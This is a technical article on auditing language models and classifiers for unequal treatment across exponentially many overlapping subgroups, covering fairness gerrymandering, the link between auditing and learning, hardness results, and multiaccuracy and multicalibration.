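# Auditing model behaviour across exponentially many overlapping user subgroups

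## Why checking one attribute at a time can miss unequal treatment

A fairness audit compares how an AI system treats different groups of people. For example, it might compare how often a hiring tool rejects women and men, or how often a chatbot refuses requests from younger and older users. Audits have usually checked one attribute at a time, and most audits of language models still do, as Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM GerryMandering*. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have also worked on audits that cover groups defined by several attributes, such as older women or young Muslim men. These groups overlap, because one person belongs to many of them, and their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so testing each one separately soon becomes infeasible.

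The standard example of what a one-attribute audit can miss comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Take a population in which half the people are black and half white, half are men and half women, and race and gender are independent, so that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. A classifier (a program that gives each person a yes or a no) accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rates are:

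| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, or one race with another, finds a 50% acceptance rate in each group. Comparing error rates doesn't reveal the problem either. If half the people in every combination of race and gender deserve acceptance, the false positive rate (the share of undeserving people whom the classifier accepts) is also 50% for each race and each gender, but 0% or 100% for each combination. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result.

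Nobody is likely to build this classifier on purpose, but milder versions occur in practice. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes DeGraffenreid v General Motors, in which five Black women sued over seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all of those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in the layoff. The court found no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had been hiring women for years, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. It refused to consider race and sex together because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

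A language model has produced a similar cancellation. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with randomly assigned names that signalled race and gender. Black candidates scored 0.074 points below white candidates overall, a gap barely distinguishable from zero. Compared with white men, though, Black men scored 0.303 points lower, Black women 0.379 higher and white women 0.223 higher. With equal numbers in each combination, Black candidates average 0.038 points above white men and white candidates average 0.112 above them, which gives the 0.074 gap. A check on race alone would therefore have found almost nothing, even though Black men faced a penalty worth 1.4 percentage points of hiring probability if an employer took everyone who scored 80 or more. A check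 on gender alone would have found that women scored 0.452 points above men, but it would not have singled out Black men.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 give different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked fourteen models for yes/no decisions on 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in a Black-coded or white-coded name, and ran a similar comparison of men and women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap on either attribute, with differences of 0.14 percentage points in favour of Black-coded names and 0.11 in favour of men. But the paper reports race and gender separately, and the classifier in the table would also produce two null results. The paper's results therefore don't show whether GPT-5.4-mini treats any combination of race and gender badly.

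### Subgroups, mass and disparity

Write $x$ for a user's attributes. A *subgroup* is the set of users who meet some condition on $x$, and a function $g$ represents it: $g(x)$ is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Subgroups may overlap. The *group family* $G$ is the collection of all subgroups that the auditor undertakes to cover. The *mass* of a subgroup is the share of the user population that belongs to it, and its *disparity* is the difference between the rate of some behaviour in the subgroup and the rate in the whole population. Multiplying the two gives the *mass-weighted disparity*. Kearns and colleagues count a classifier as fair if, for every $g$ in $G$,

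$$\text{mass}(g) \times |\text{disparity}(g)| \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a limit that the auditor sets. A subgroup that breaks the limit is an *unfairness certificate*.

In the race and gender example, women, men and each race all have a mass of 0.5 and a disparity of 0. Black women have a mass of 0.25 and a disparity of −0.5, so their mass-weighted disparity is 0.125 in size. If the limit is 0.05, the classifier passes when the group family contains only the four single-attribute subgroups. Adding the four combinations of race and gender yields four certificates, because each combination exceeds the limit.

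Multiplying by mass stops sampling error in small subgroups from dominating the results. Sampling error is the difference between a rate in a sample and the true rate that arises from chance alone. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of requests no matter who asks, and the data contain 25 requests from some subgroup, each from a different user. On average, five will be refused, but in about 17 out of every 1,000 such subgroups, ten or more will be refused by chance. An auditor who looks through thousands of small subgroups will therefore find some with at least double the normal refusal rate even if the chatbot treats everyone alike.

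Weighting each gap by the subgroup's share of users also lowers the standard for small subgroups. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, the rate for a subgroup that makes up 10% of users may differ from the overall rate by 10 percentage points. At 2% of users the allowance is 50 points, and below 1% the limit has no effect, because rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that small groups include many of the people whom fairness standards are meant to protect, and that a group with a small share of the data can be large in absolute numbers. In a service with 100 million users, for example, half a percent is 500,000 people. For a group with only 25 records, reporting that the result is unknown is easier to defend than reporting that the model is fair. The objection applies well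 beyond this one definition, because most of the theory of subgroup audits bounds gaps weighted by subgroup size.

### How many subgroups there are

With $d$ yes/no attributes there are $2^d$ full profiles, meaning combinations that specify a value for every attribute. Realistic attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues get 2,592 profiles from a modest European list of three yes/no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. Ten attributes with four values each give $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 profiles, so even a million users would be too few to have one person per profile.

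Many subgroups of interest specify only some attributes, as "women over 60" specifies only two. An attribute with four values therefore has five possible settings (the four values and "unspecified"), so ten such attributes give $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 subgroups, counting the whole population as one. Similarly, $d$ yes/no attributes give $3^d$, the bound used in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025). The paper's largest test on US census data had 14 attributes and more than 5 billion subgroups. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit for such searches, gives the figure as 5,772,124,799.

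An auditor can test only the full profiles when measuring plain disparities, but must also test the broad subgroups when disparities are mass-weighted. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves that fairness across all combinations implies fairness for single attributes, but not the reverse. For example, the acceptance rate for women is an average over all the profiles that include women, so if each of those rates is close to the overall rate, the average is too. This reasoning fails for mass-weighted disparities because a profile with a millionth of the population has a mass-weighted disparity of at most a millionth. Every profile that small would pass any sensible limit, even if the model rejected every woman.

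Another shortcut is to check only pairs of attributes. Ten four-valued attributes have only 720 pairs of values, which is manageable; Rahul and colleagues test 738 pairs across six attributes of invented personas. But checking pairs can miss unequal treatment, just as checking single attributes can. Suppose three yes/no attributes are independent and evenly split, and a classifier accepts people who have an even number of them and rejects everyone else. The acceptance rate is then 50% for every value of a single attribute and every pair of values, but 0% or 100% for every combination of all three. The same construction works with four attributes or ten. Only testing can show whether real models treat combinations of three or more attributes this way. A clever search doesn't avoid the difficulty in general, because finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case.

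### Choosing the group family

An audit can't cover every conceivable set of people. If a model makes mistakes, the users it fails form a group, and the model fails 100% of that group. Kearns and colleagues use this case to explain why demanding fairness towards every subset makes no sense, because any imperfect classifier would violate that demand. The auditor therefore has to fix in advance which rules may define a subgroup, for instance "any combination of values of these ten attributes".

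Choosing which subgroups to check is partly a value judgement. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) describes a dilemma: an auditor who keeps splitting groups ends up with individuals, but stopping earlier requires a reason for stopping there. Kong imagines a company where Asian men on work visas with degrees from East Coast universities have done well, and Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees have not. A hiring model trained on the company's records learns to favour the first group. The data alone don't show whether the second group needs protection or its record is a coincidence.

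One way to choose which groups to check is to follow the law. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to compare each category's selection rate with that of the most selected category. CIO Dive lists the categories as sex, race and ethnicity, and the intersections of these. This audit would catch the classifier in the table, but the required categories don't include age or disability. Kong objects to relying on legal lists because they lag behind: protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is recent, and if a dataset records only "male" and "female", no family of groups built from it can include nonbinary people.

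Researchers have proposed other principles for choosing which groups to protect. Kearns and colleagues want large, structured subgroups, for which enough data exist. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) would include only groups that represent plausible causes of inequality in the given context, and rejects computational convenience as the criterion. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) says a definition should protect both single attributes and their combinations, and minorities in particular. Kong considers selecting groups by statistical convenience another form of gerrymandering, because oppression is one reason some groups are scarce in the data. This objection seems right but incomplete. A shortage of data prevents an auditor from guaranteeing anything about a group, but it is no reason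 to think the group matters less. Dropping the statistical criterion doesn't create the missing data, though an auditor can at least report which groups the audit left out.

### What auditors try to establish, and from what

People use the word "audit" for jobs of quite different difficulty. An auditor may want to *detect* whether any subgroup in the family has a disparity above the limit, to *locate* that subgroup, or to *certify* that no such subgroup exists. An unfairness certificate settles detection and location together. (Checking a subgroup that someone has already named is far easier than any of these, and the toolkit by Matilla and colleagues has a separate function for it.)

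Certifying a model as fair takes more than failing to find a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate this with two tests of whether a model performs well enough for every group, say with at least 70% accuracy. The "optimist" test treats the model as fair until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" test treats it as unfair until the data show otherwise. Their formula allows for sampling error at the usual 5% level but ignores the number of groups tested. For a subgroup with 25 people in the data, the optimist test fails the model only if it is right for 13 or fewer, and the pessimist test passes it only if it is right for 21 or more. The two tests therefore disagree if the model is right for 14 to 20 people. With 1,000 people, they disagree only if accuracy is between roughly 68% and 72%.

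The behaviour under audit matters too. Yes/no decisions are the simplest case, because every subgroup has a rate. Predicted probabilities call for a check of *calibration*: among the cases to which a model assigns probability $v$, the event should occur with frequency $v$. This can also fail inside subgroups and hold overall. Suppose a model gives 200 loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying and 140 of them repay. If 90 of the 100 women repay and 50 of the 100 men, the model is calibrated for the 200 together and wrong by 20 points for each sex. (Multicalibration is the requirement that predictions be nearly calibrated within every subgroup of a group family.)

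An auditor can compute a rate from generated text only after defining what to count. A refusal is close to a yes/no decision, and chatbots' refusal rates can differ with who the user appears to be. Tone and helpfulness need a score, perhaps from another language model that judges the answers, and that judge may have biases too. Rahul and colleagues avoid free text by having models answer 82 questionnaire items about each persona. These answers are easy to quantify, but they measure what a model attributes to people, which is different from how it would treat them.

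Auditors can use records of real users or write their own prompts. Records reflect each subgroup's true mass and the requests that people really make. But their attributes are correlated, and rare combinations have few members. If most of the Muslim users in a log are young, for example, the effects of religion and age are hard to separate. For these reasons, Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 personas with nearly independent attributes. Auditors can also write counterfactual prompts, which make the same request and differ only in what they reveal about the user, as the paired profiles of Gao and colleagues do. Any difference in a model's average response must then come from the revealed attribute or from the way the prompt signals it, such as a name. In such an experiment, the auditor sets the masses. If each combination of race and gender gets a quarter of the prompts, Black women have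 a mass of 0.25 whatever their share of real applicants, and a mass-weighted disparity describes that invented population until someone reweights it.

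## Searching for the worst-treated subgroup as a learning problem

An auditor who can't test every subgroup separately can train a model to predict the audited behaviour from users' attributes. If the attributes help to predict which requests a chatbot refuses, then some subgroup has an unusual refusal rate, and the predictor shows where to look. A short calculation makes this precise. Let $Y$ be 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and let $b$ be its overall rate. Then for any subgroup $g$,

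$$E[g(x)(Y-b)] = \Pr[g(x)=1]\times\big(\Pr[Y=1\mid g(x)=1]-b\big).$$

The left side averages $Y-b$ over the whole population, counting non-members as zero. The average of $Y-b$ among members is the subgroup's disparity, so the result is the signed disparity weighted by the subgroup's mass. Finding the worst-treated subgroup by this measure therefore means finding the $g$ in the group family whose membership has the largest covariance with the centred behaviour $Y-b$.

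Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of requests, and each user sends one. Every refusal then scores 0.96 and every answer scores −0.04. If the chatbot refuses 14% of requests from a subgroup containing 2% of users, the subgroup's average score is 0.14 × 0.96 − 0.86 × 0.04 = 0.10. Multiplying this by the subgroup's mass, 0.02, gives a mass-weighted disparity of 0.002.

An audit with a limit of 0.01 passes this model, even though the model refuses the subgroup's members 3.5 times as often as the average user. Among a million users, 20,000 belong to the subgroup, and they receive about 2,000 more refusals than they would at the overall rate. The limit allows a gap of 50 percentage points for a subgroup of 2%, which is especially loose here because refusals are rare. Even a subgroup made up of exactly the users who were refused would have a mass-weighted disparity of only 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. It seems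 better to base the limit on the smallest problem worth catching. An auditor who cares about a gap of 5 percentage points in 2% of users needs a limit just under 0.001 and enough data to support it.

### Why auditing and learning are equivalent

Kearns and colleagues define an auditing algorithm by two thresholds, $\gamma$ and a smaller $\gamma'$. The algorithm receives a random sample of people's protected attributes together with the classifier's decisions. It doesn't receive the classifier's other inputs and may have no information that they exist. If some subgroup in the family has a mass-weighted disparity of at least $\gamma$, the algorithm must, with probability $1-\delta$, output a certificate of size at least $\gamma'$. If no subgroup's disparity exceeds $\gamma'$, it must answer "fair". Its running time may grow only polynomially in $1/\gamma'$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

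The matching task in learning theory is *weak agnostic learning*. The learner receives labelled examples and is called agnostic because it cannot assume anything about how the labels arose. If some rule in the class has error at most $1/2-\varepsilon$, the learner must find a rule in the class with error at most $1/2-\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ may be smaller than $\varepsilon$. The learning is called weak because the rule it finds only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

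Kearns and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for either task yields one for the other, with some loss in the parameters. They state the theorem for classifiers that accept exactly half of all people. At that base rate, the share of people for whom $g(x)$ equals the decision $Y$ is

$$\Pr[g(x)=Y] = \tfrac12 + 2\,E\big[g(x)(Y-\tfrac12)\big].$$

In the previous section's race and gender example, Black women have a mass-weighted disparity of −0.125. The rule "the classifier accepts only Black women" is therefore right for 25% of people, and the reverse rule, "it accepts everyone except Black women", is right for 75%.

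A learner can serve as an auditor if it is trained to predict the classifier's decisions from people's attributes. If a subgroup has a mass-weighted disparity of size $\gamma$, then membership in the subgroup or in its complement predicts the decisions with accuracy at least $1/2+\gamma$. (The formula above gives $1/2+2\gamma$, but the weaker bound is enough for the proof.) The learner then returns a rule with accuracy at least $1/2+\gamma-\varepsilon$. By the same formula, this rule has a mass-weighted disparity of at least $(\gamma-\varepsilon)/2$, so it is a certificate.

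An auditor can be used as a learner by treating the labels as a classifier's outputs. If a rule in the class predicts the labels correctly with probability $1/2+\gamma$, the subgroup it defines has a mass-weighted disparity of at least $\gamma/2$, so the auditor must return a subgroup whose disparity is at least $\gamma/2-\varepsilon$. Membership in that subgroup or in its complement then predicts the labels with accuracy at least $1/2+\gamma/2-\varepsilon$.

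Both directions assume that the group family contains the complement of each of its subgroups. The family of conjunctions, such as "women over 60", doesn't, but an auditor can get the same effect by searching again with the labels flipped. The theorem also covers false positive rates, because an auditor can run the same procedure on only the people who deserve rejection.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar link for predicted probabilities. It studies how much decision-makers could gain by adjusting a model's probabilities with functions from a chosen family, and shows that estimating this gain reduces to agnostic learning of thresholds on those functions.

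### Rare behaviours

Ordinary learning works badly when the refusal rate is far from one half, as it is here at 4%. Predicting that the model never refuses is right 96% of the time, while predicting that it refuses everyone in the subgroup with a 14% refusal rate, and nobody else, is right only 94.6% of the time. A learner that minimises errors will therefore miss this subgroup, along with any other whose refusal rate is below 50%.

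Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, derive the exact relation for every base rate. For a subgroup of mass $m$,

$$\Pr[g(x)=Y] = bm+(1-b)(1-m)+2\,E[g(x)(Y-b)].$$

When $b$ is one half, the first two terms add up to one half whatever the subgroup's size. When $b$ is small, they are larger for smaller subgroups, so maximising accuracy favours the empty subgroup, which is the prediction "never refuses". Among subgroups of equal size, the two terms are constant, so the most accurate predictor is also the subgroup with the most excess refusals. Hsu and colleagues therefore search one size at a time and keep the worst result. With $n$ steps between the smallest and largest sizes, the mass-weighted disparity they find is at most $2/n$ below the maximum, provided the attributes are continuous enough to vary subgroup size smoothly.

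The more common remedy is *cost-sensitive learning*, which penalizes some mistakes more than others. In the chatbot example, the penalty should be 0.96 for a missed refusal and 0.04 for a false alarm, a ratio of 24 to 1. Predicting refusals for a subgroup then lowers the expected penalty whenever the subgroup's refusal rate is above 4%, and the reduction equals $E[g(x)(Y-b)]$. Kearns and colleagues set up their auditor's search in this form. Weighting the data by these penalties also gives refusals and answers the same total weight (0.04 × 0.96 each), so the weighted data have a base rate of one half and the equivalence theorem applies to them. In the weighted data, membership in the 14% subgroup predicts refusals with 52.6% accuracy, a small but usable advantage. However, reweighting changes the distribution of attributes and can invalidate guarantees that hold only for particular distributions,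 so Hsu and colleagues avoid it.

### The search in practice

An audit of this kind takes five steps:

1. Split the records at random into a search set and a test set, with all of a user's records in the same set.
2. In the search set, compute the overall rate $b$ and give each record the score $Y-b$.
3. Fit a model that predicts the score from the user's attributes. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression in their experiments on the Communities and Crime data, and a decision tree is another option. Repeat with the sign of the scores reversed, to look for subgroups in which the behaviour is unusually rare.
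4. Read off a subgroup. With a regression, this can be everyone whose predicted score is above zero. With a tree, each leaf is a conjunction, such as "women over 60 who write in Spanish".
5. In the test set, estimate the mass and disparity of that one subgroup, with a confidence interval for their product. If the whole interval lies beyond the limit, the subgroup is a certificate.

The last step needs fresh data because the search tends to select subgroups that had unusually many refusals by chance, and there is no reason to expect the same excess in the test set.

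A regression produces a *halfspace*, or linear threshold, which is the set of users for whom a weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cut-off. Halfspaces can express every conjunction of yes/no attributes, but they are harder to explain to a regulator than a group like "women over 60".

Linear regression can also miss subgroups that are in the family. In the race and gender example, a regression on the two attributes gives each a coefficient of zero, so it predicts the same score for everyone. The search finds no subgroup, even though Black women form a halfspace. A decision tree that stops when no single split helps will fail in the same way. The auditor can add the product of race and gender as another input, but a cancellation among three attributes could still make the search fail.

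An exact search avoids this problem. The toolkit by Matilla and colleagues uses mixed-integer optimisation (a method for optimising over yes/no choices under constraints) to find the conjunction with the largest gap between its share of all positive outcomes and its share of all negative ones. In a made-up dataset with three races and four age bands, where approval rates were equal across races and across ages, it returned blue people aged 0 to 18, with a gap of 0.111. This gap equals the mass-weighted disparity divided by $b(1-b)$. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so both measures are largest for the same subgroup, but the gap is easier to interpret when the behaviour is rare. The chatbot's subgroup with a 14% refusal rate accounts for 7% of refusals and 1.8% of answers, a gap of 5.2 percentage points.

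### Why no fast search is sure to succeed

Because of the equivalence theorem, negative results from learning theory also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are distributions of users on which no polynomial-time auditor succeeds. This holds when subgroups are defined by conjunctions, halfspaces or bounded-degree polynomial thresholds.

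*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that even when some conjunction correctly labels 99% of a set of examples, finding a halfspace that correctly labels 51% is NP-hard. The same holds for any other constants above 50% and below 100%. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So even if a model based nearly all its decisions on one conjunction of user attributes, no fast method that outputs conjunctions or halfspaces would be sure to find any subgroup with a noticeable disparity. The theorem's base rate of one half doesn't exclude these hard cases, because their labels must split almost evenly. Otherwise, always guessing the more common label would be right more than 51% of the time.

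*Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019) proves that the problem stays NP-hard even if the auditor uses a richer model, which may be any function of a fixed number of halfspaces. The evidence is different for unrestricted learners, which may output any program, such as a large neural network. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* points out that such a learner for conjunctions would also learn DNF formulas (conjunctions joined by "or"), which was a major open problem at the time. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that no NP-hardness result covers unrestricted learners of halfspaces. Its own hardness result assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute random K-XOR formulas, which are random systems of parity equations. Unrestricted learners matter to auditors because even an opaque predictor can reveal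 a disparity. If it beats chance on balanced data, the users it flags form a subgroup with an unusual rate, though that subgroup may be outside the chosen family and have no short description.

These worst-case results show that hard populations exist, but a chatbot's actual users may not be one. Feldman and colleagues construct quite special examples, in which positive and negative cases match in their first few moments (averages, pairwise correlations and so on) and the hidden rule involves a great many attributes.

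The limit on mass-weighted disparity also rules out many long conjunctions. If 50 yes/no attributes are independent and evenly split, a conjunction of seven covers less than 0.8% of users, so its mass-weighted disparity cannot exceed a limit of 0.01. That leaves about 1.1 billion conjunctions of up to six attributes, out of roughly $7\times10^{23}$ in total, which a computer can check one by one. Real attributes are less evenly split. If most people share most values (for example, most have no disability and have never been in prison), a long conjunction can still cover a large share of users, so an auditor can't rule it out by its length.

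### Gaussian attributes

Hsu and colleagues test whether the difficulty disappears when the attributes follow a simple distribution, and their results are mixed. They use about the simplest distribution available, in which every attribute is an independent, normally distributed number, and take halfspaces as the subgroups.

The positive result covers *homogeneous* halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the population average, so each contains exactly half of all people. For any fixed error $\varepsilon$, the algorithm finds a subgroup whose disparity is within $2\varepsilon$ of the worst one, in time polynomial in the number of attributes $d$, but it needs about $d^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ samples. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exponent is a polynomial in 100, so the algorithm is impractical, though it proves that the task is possible in principle.

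For general halfspaces, whose boundary may lie anywhere, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a subgroup with even a tiny fraction of the worst mass-weighted disparity. This remains true if the auditor only has to say whether an unfair subgroup exists. The proof uses a classifier that divides the population into thin parallel stripes and alternately accepts and rejects them. A halfspace with its boundary in the right place contains one more accepted stripe than rejected ones, which gives it a small disparity. But to anyone who doesn't know the direction of the stripes, the decisions look random. An algorithm that could distinguish them from random decisions would solve *Learning With Errors* (LWE), the problem of detecting a hidden linear equation in noisy modular arithmetic, which cryptographers believe is hard enough to base encryption on.

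*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the negative result to homogeneous halfspaces by showing that a cut through the centre of the stripes already has a detectable advantage. This is compatible with the earlier algorithm, which works for an error that stays fixed as the number of attributes grows, because the hardness result concerns disparities that shrink slowly as attributes are added.

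Both negative results depend on the hardness of LWE, a problem in lattice cryptography. Anthropic recently found a new quantum attack on some structured variants of LWE, but the auditing results use the unstructured kind. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured kind, quantum or classical, so the auditing results still stand.

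Few real user attributes are independent and normally distributed, and Hsu and colleagues leave conjunctions under such distributions to future work.

### When the search finds nothing

To check a candidate subgroup, an auditor only has to count how many users in the test set belong to it and how often the behaviour occurs among them. None of the hardness results applies to this step. The check is the same whether the candidate came from a regression, a neural network or a journalist's hunch. If the disparity holds up on fresh data, it is real, up to sampling error.

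A search that finds nothing establishes much less, because the heuristic may have missed a harmed subgroup, as linear regression misses Black women in the race and gender example. Hsu and colleagues criticise the use of linear regression in this field because it performs well on some datasets but offers no guarantee, even in principle. They also caution against treating a mixed-integer solver's failure to find a harmed subgroup as proof of fairness, since commercial solvers owe some of their speed to rounding and complex shortcuts that can wrongly rule out a solution. The same caution applies to the "provably optimal" subgroups of Matilla and colleagues, although the risk there is a software error, which seems a smaller worry than a method that misses simple cases by design.

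Some searches do support a claim that no large disparity exists. If the family of subgroups is small enough to enumerate, the auditor can check every one, and only sampling error remains. Hsu and colleagues describe another method, which uses existing tests of whether data have the properties that certain learning algorithms need. If a dataset passes such a test and the algorithm then finds no large disparity, the auditor can certify that the classifier has none within that family. So far this method works only when the subgroups are halfspaces and the attributes are numerical and well-behaved.

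An auditor can at least measure how much an ordinary heuristic tends to miss. One way is to pick a subgroup, change enough of its recorded answers to refusals to create a known disparity, and check whether the search finds it. Repeating this with subgroups of different sizes and numbers of attributes shows roughly what the search can detect in that dataset, though it can't rule out patterns the auditor didn't think to plant.

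## Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Many AI systems output a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and leave the decision to someone else. An auditor can check whether the predictions for each subgroup match what happened to its members. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability, or score, for a person with attributes $x$, and let $Y$ be the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The previous section described a search for the subgroup with the largest $E[g(x)(Y-b)]$, where $b$ is the overall rate. Replacing $b$ with $f(x)$ turns it into a search for the subgroup whose predictions are most biased. This search is no easier in the worst case, because the auditor might face a model that predicts $b$ for everyone.

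### The two definitions

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced both notions. They called the weaker one accuracy in expectation, and later papers call it *multiaccuracy*. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of the event for a person with attributes $x$. A predictor is $\alpha$-multiaccurate on a group family $G$ if, for every subgroup $g$ in $G$,

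$$\big|\,E[f(x)-p^*(x)\mid g(x)=1]\,\big|\le\alpha.$$

Nobody observes $p^*$, but with enough members, the average outcome in a subgroup is close to the average of $p^*$ there.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use a version that weights the error by the subgroup's mass:

$$\big|\,E[g(x)(f(x)-Y)]\,\big|\le\alpha.$$

Like the limit on mass-weighted disparity, this version tolerates larger average errors in smaller subgroups.

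*Multicalibration*, which requires near-calibration within every subgroup, applies the tolerance to each score $v$ separately:

$$\big|\,E[p^*(x)\mid g(x)=1,\ f(x)=v]-v\,\big|\le\alpha.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow exceptions to calibration for up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each subgroup, because some scores go to too few people to check. Algorithms usually sort scores into bins, such as 0.1 to 0.2, and check each bin.

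In *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao weight the error on each slice (the members of a subgroup whose scores fall in one bin) by the slice's share of all users. If a model assigns each user one of 100 scores at random, each slice contains at most about 1% of users. No weighted error can then be much above 0.01, so the model passes if the limit is slightly higher than that. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) avoids this problem by adding up the weighted errors over all scores. If everyone's true probability is 0.5 and the random scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the total is about 0.25.

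Multiaccuracy guarantees that a model's scores are neither too high nor too low on average for any subgroup in the family, which is of little help to a member interpreting her own score. Multicalibration lets her interpret it. Suppose a 65-year-old woman receives a score of 0.3, and the family includes women and people over 60 as subgroups. Then about 30% of the women who receive 0.3 will experience the event, and so will about 30% of the people over 60 who receive it. Her own probability may still not be 0.3, since the people who share her score may differ in ways that no subgroup in the family captures.

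### When the average is right and every score is wrong

Suppose a bank's model gives half of a subgroup a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, but their true repayment rates are 0.3 and 0.7. The average score and the average repayment rate are both 0.5, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy exactly on this subgroup, even though every score is off by 0.2. If the bank lends to anyone with at least a 25% chance of repaying, it would turn away the lower-scoring half, whose true chance is 30%.

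Multiaccuracy would detect the error only if the family also contained a subgroup that included more of one half than of the other. Multicalibration detects it without one because the two halves have different scores. The correction raises the scores of 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers those of 0.9 to 0.7.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a subgroup in which everyone's true probability is 0.5 but the predictor gives 0 to half of them and 1 to the rest. *Panprediction* (2025) gives another, in which the population has two equally common types, one that always experiences the event and one that never does. A predictor that predicts the reverse for each type is wrong about everybody, but it is perfectly multiaccurate if the only group in the family is the whole population.

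### When the family is too small

Multicalibration can also miss large errors. Divide applicants by gender and age into four equally large cells with these true repayment rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 40 and over | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both ages together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A model that predicts 0.4 for everyone is right on average for men, for women and for each age group. It is also calibrated within each of these groups, because 0.4 is the only score and 40% of those who receive it repay. The model is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on the family of single attributes, although it is off by 0.2 in every cell that combines a sex with an age group. If the family also includes these four cells, multiaccuracy is enough to detect the error, because each cell has a weighted error of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

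To correct the model, an auditor finds a violated subgroup, shifts all its members' scores by their average error, and repeats until no violation remains. Suppose the auditor starts with men under 40 and lowers their score from 0.4 to 0.2. That cell is now correct, but men as a whole, whose average score was correct before, now have an average score of 0.3 and a true rate of 0.4. If the auditor then corrects the other three cells, every score will be correct after four corrections. But if the auditor corrects men as a whole next, every man's score rises by 0.1, which moves men under 40 from the correct 0.2 to 0.3.

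### Why the corrections come to an end

Corrections to overlapping subgroups can partly undo each other, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues track the mean squared error $E[(p^*(x)-f(x))^2]$ to prove that the procedure eventually stops. The argument is simplest with the mass-weighted definition and exact averages.

Let $g$ be a violated subgroup with mass $m$, and let $\delta$ be the average of $p^*(x)-f(x)$ among its members. A violation means that $m|\delta|>\alpha$. The correction adds $\delta$ to every member's score, which lowers that member's squared error by

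$$(p^*-f)^2-(p^*-f-\delta)^2 = 2\delta(p^*-f)-\delta^2.$$

For some members this number is negative, meaning that their prediction gets worse. But the average of $p^*-f$ among members is $\delta$, so the average reduction among members is $2\delta^2-\delta^2=\delta^2$. Scores outside the subgroup don't change, so the mean squared error of the whole population falls by

$$m\delta^2=\frac{(m\delta)^2}{m}\ \ge\ (m\delta)^2\ >\ \alpha^2.$$

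If a corrected score falls below 0 or rises above 1, the algorithm moves it to the nearer limit, which brings it closer to $p^*$. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most $1/\alpha^2$ corrections. If it begins by predicting 0.5 for everyone, the error starts at no more than 0.25 and the bound improves to $1/(4\alpha^2)$, or 2,500 corrections for $\alpha=0.01$.

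In the four-cell example, the mean squared error starts at 0.04. Correcting men under 40 reduces it to 0.03, and the badly chosen correction to all men still reduces it to 0.025.

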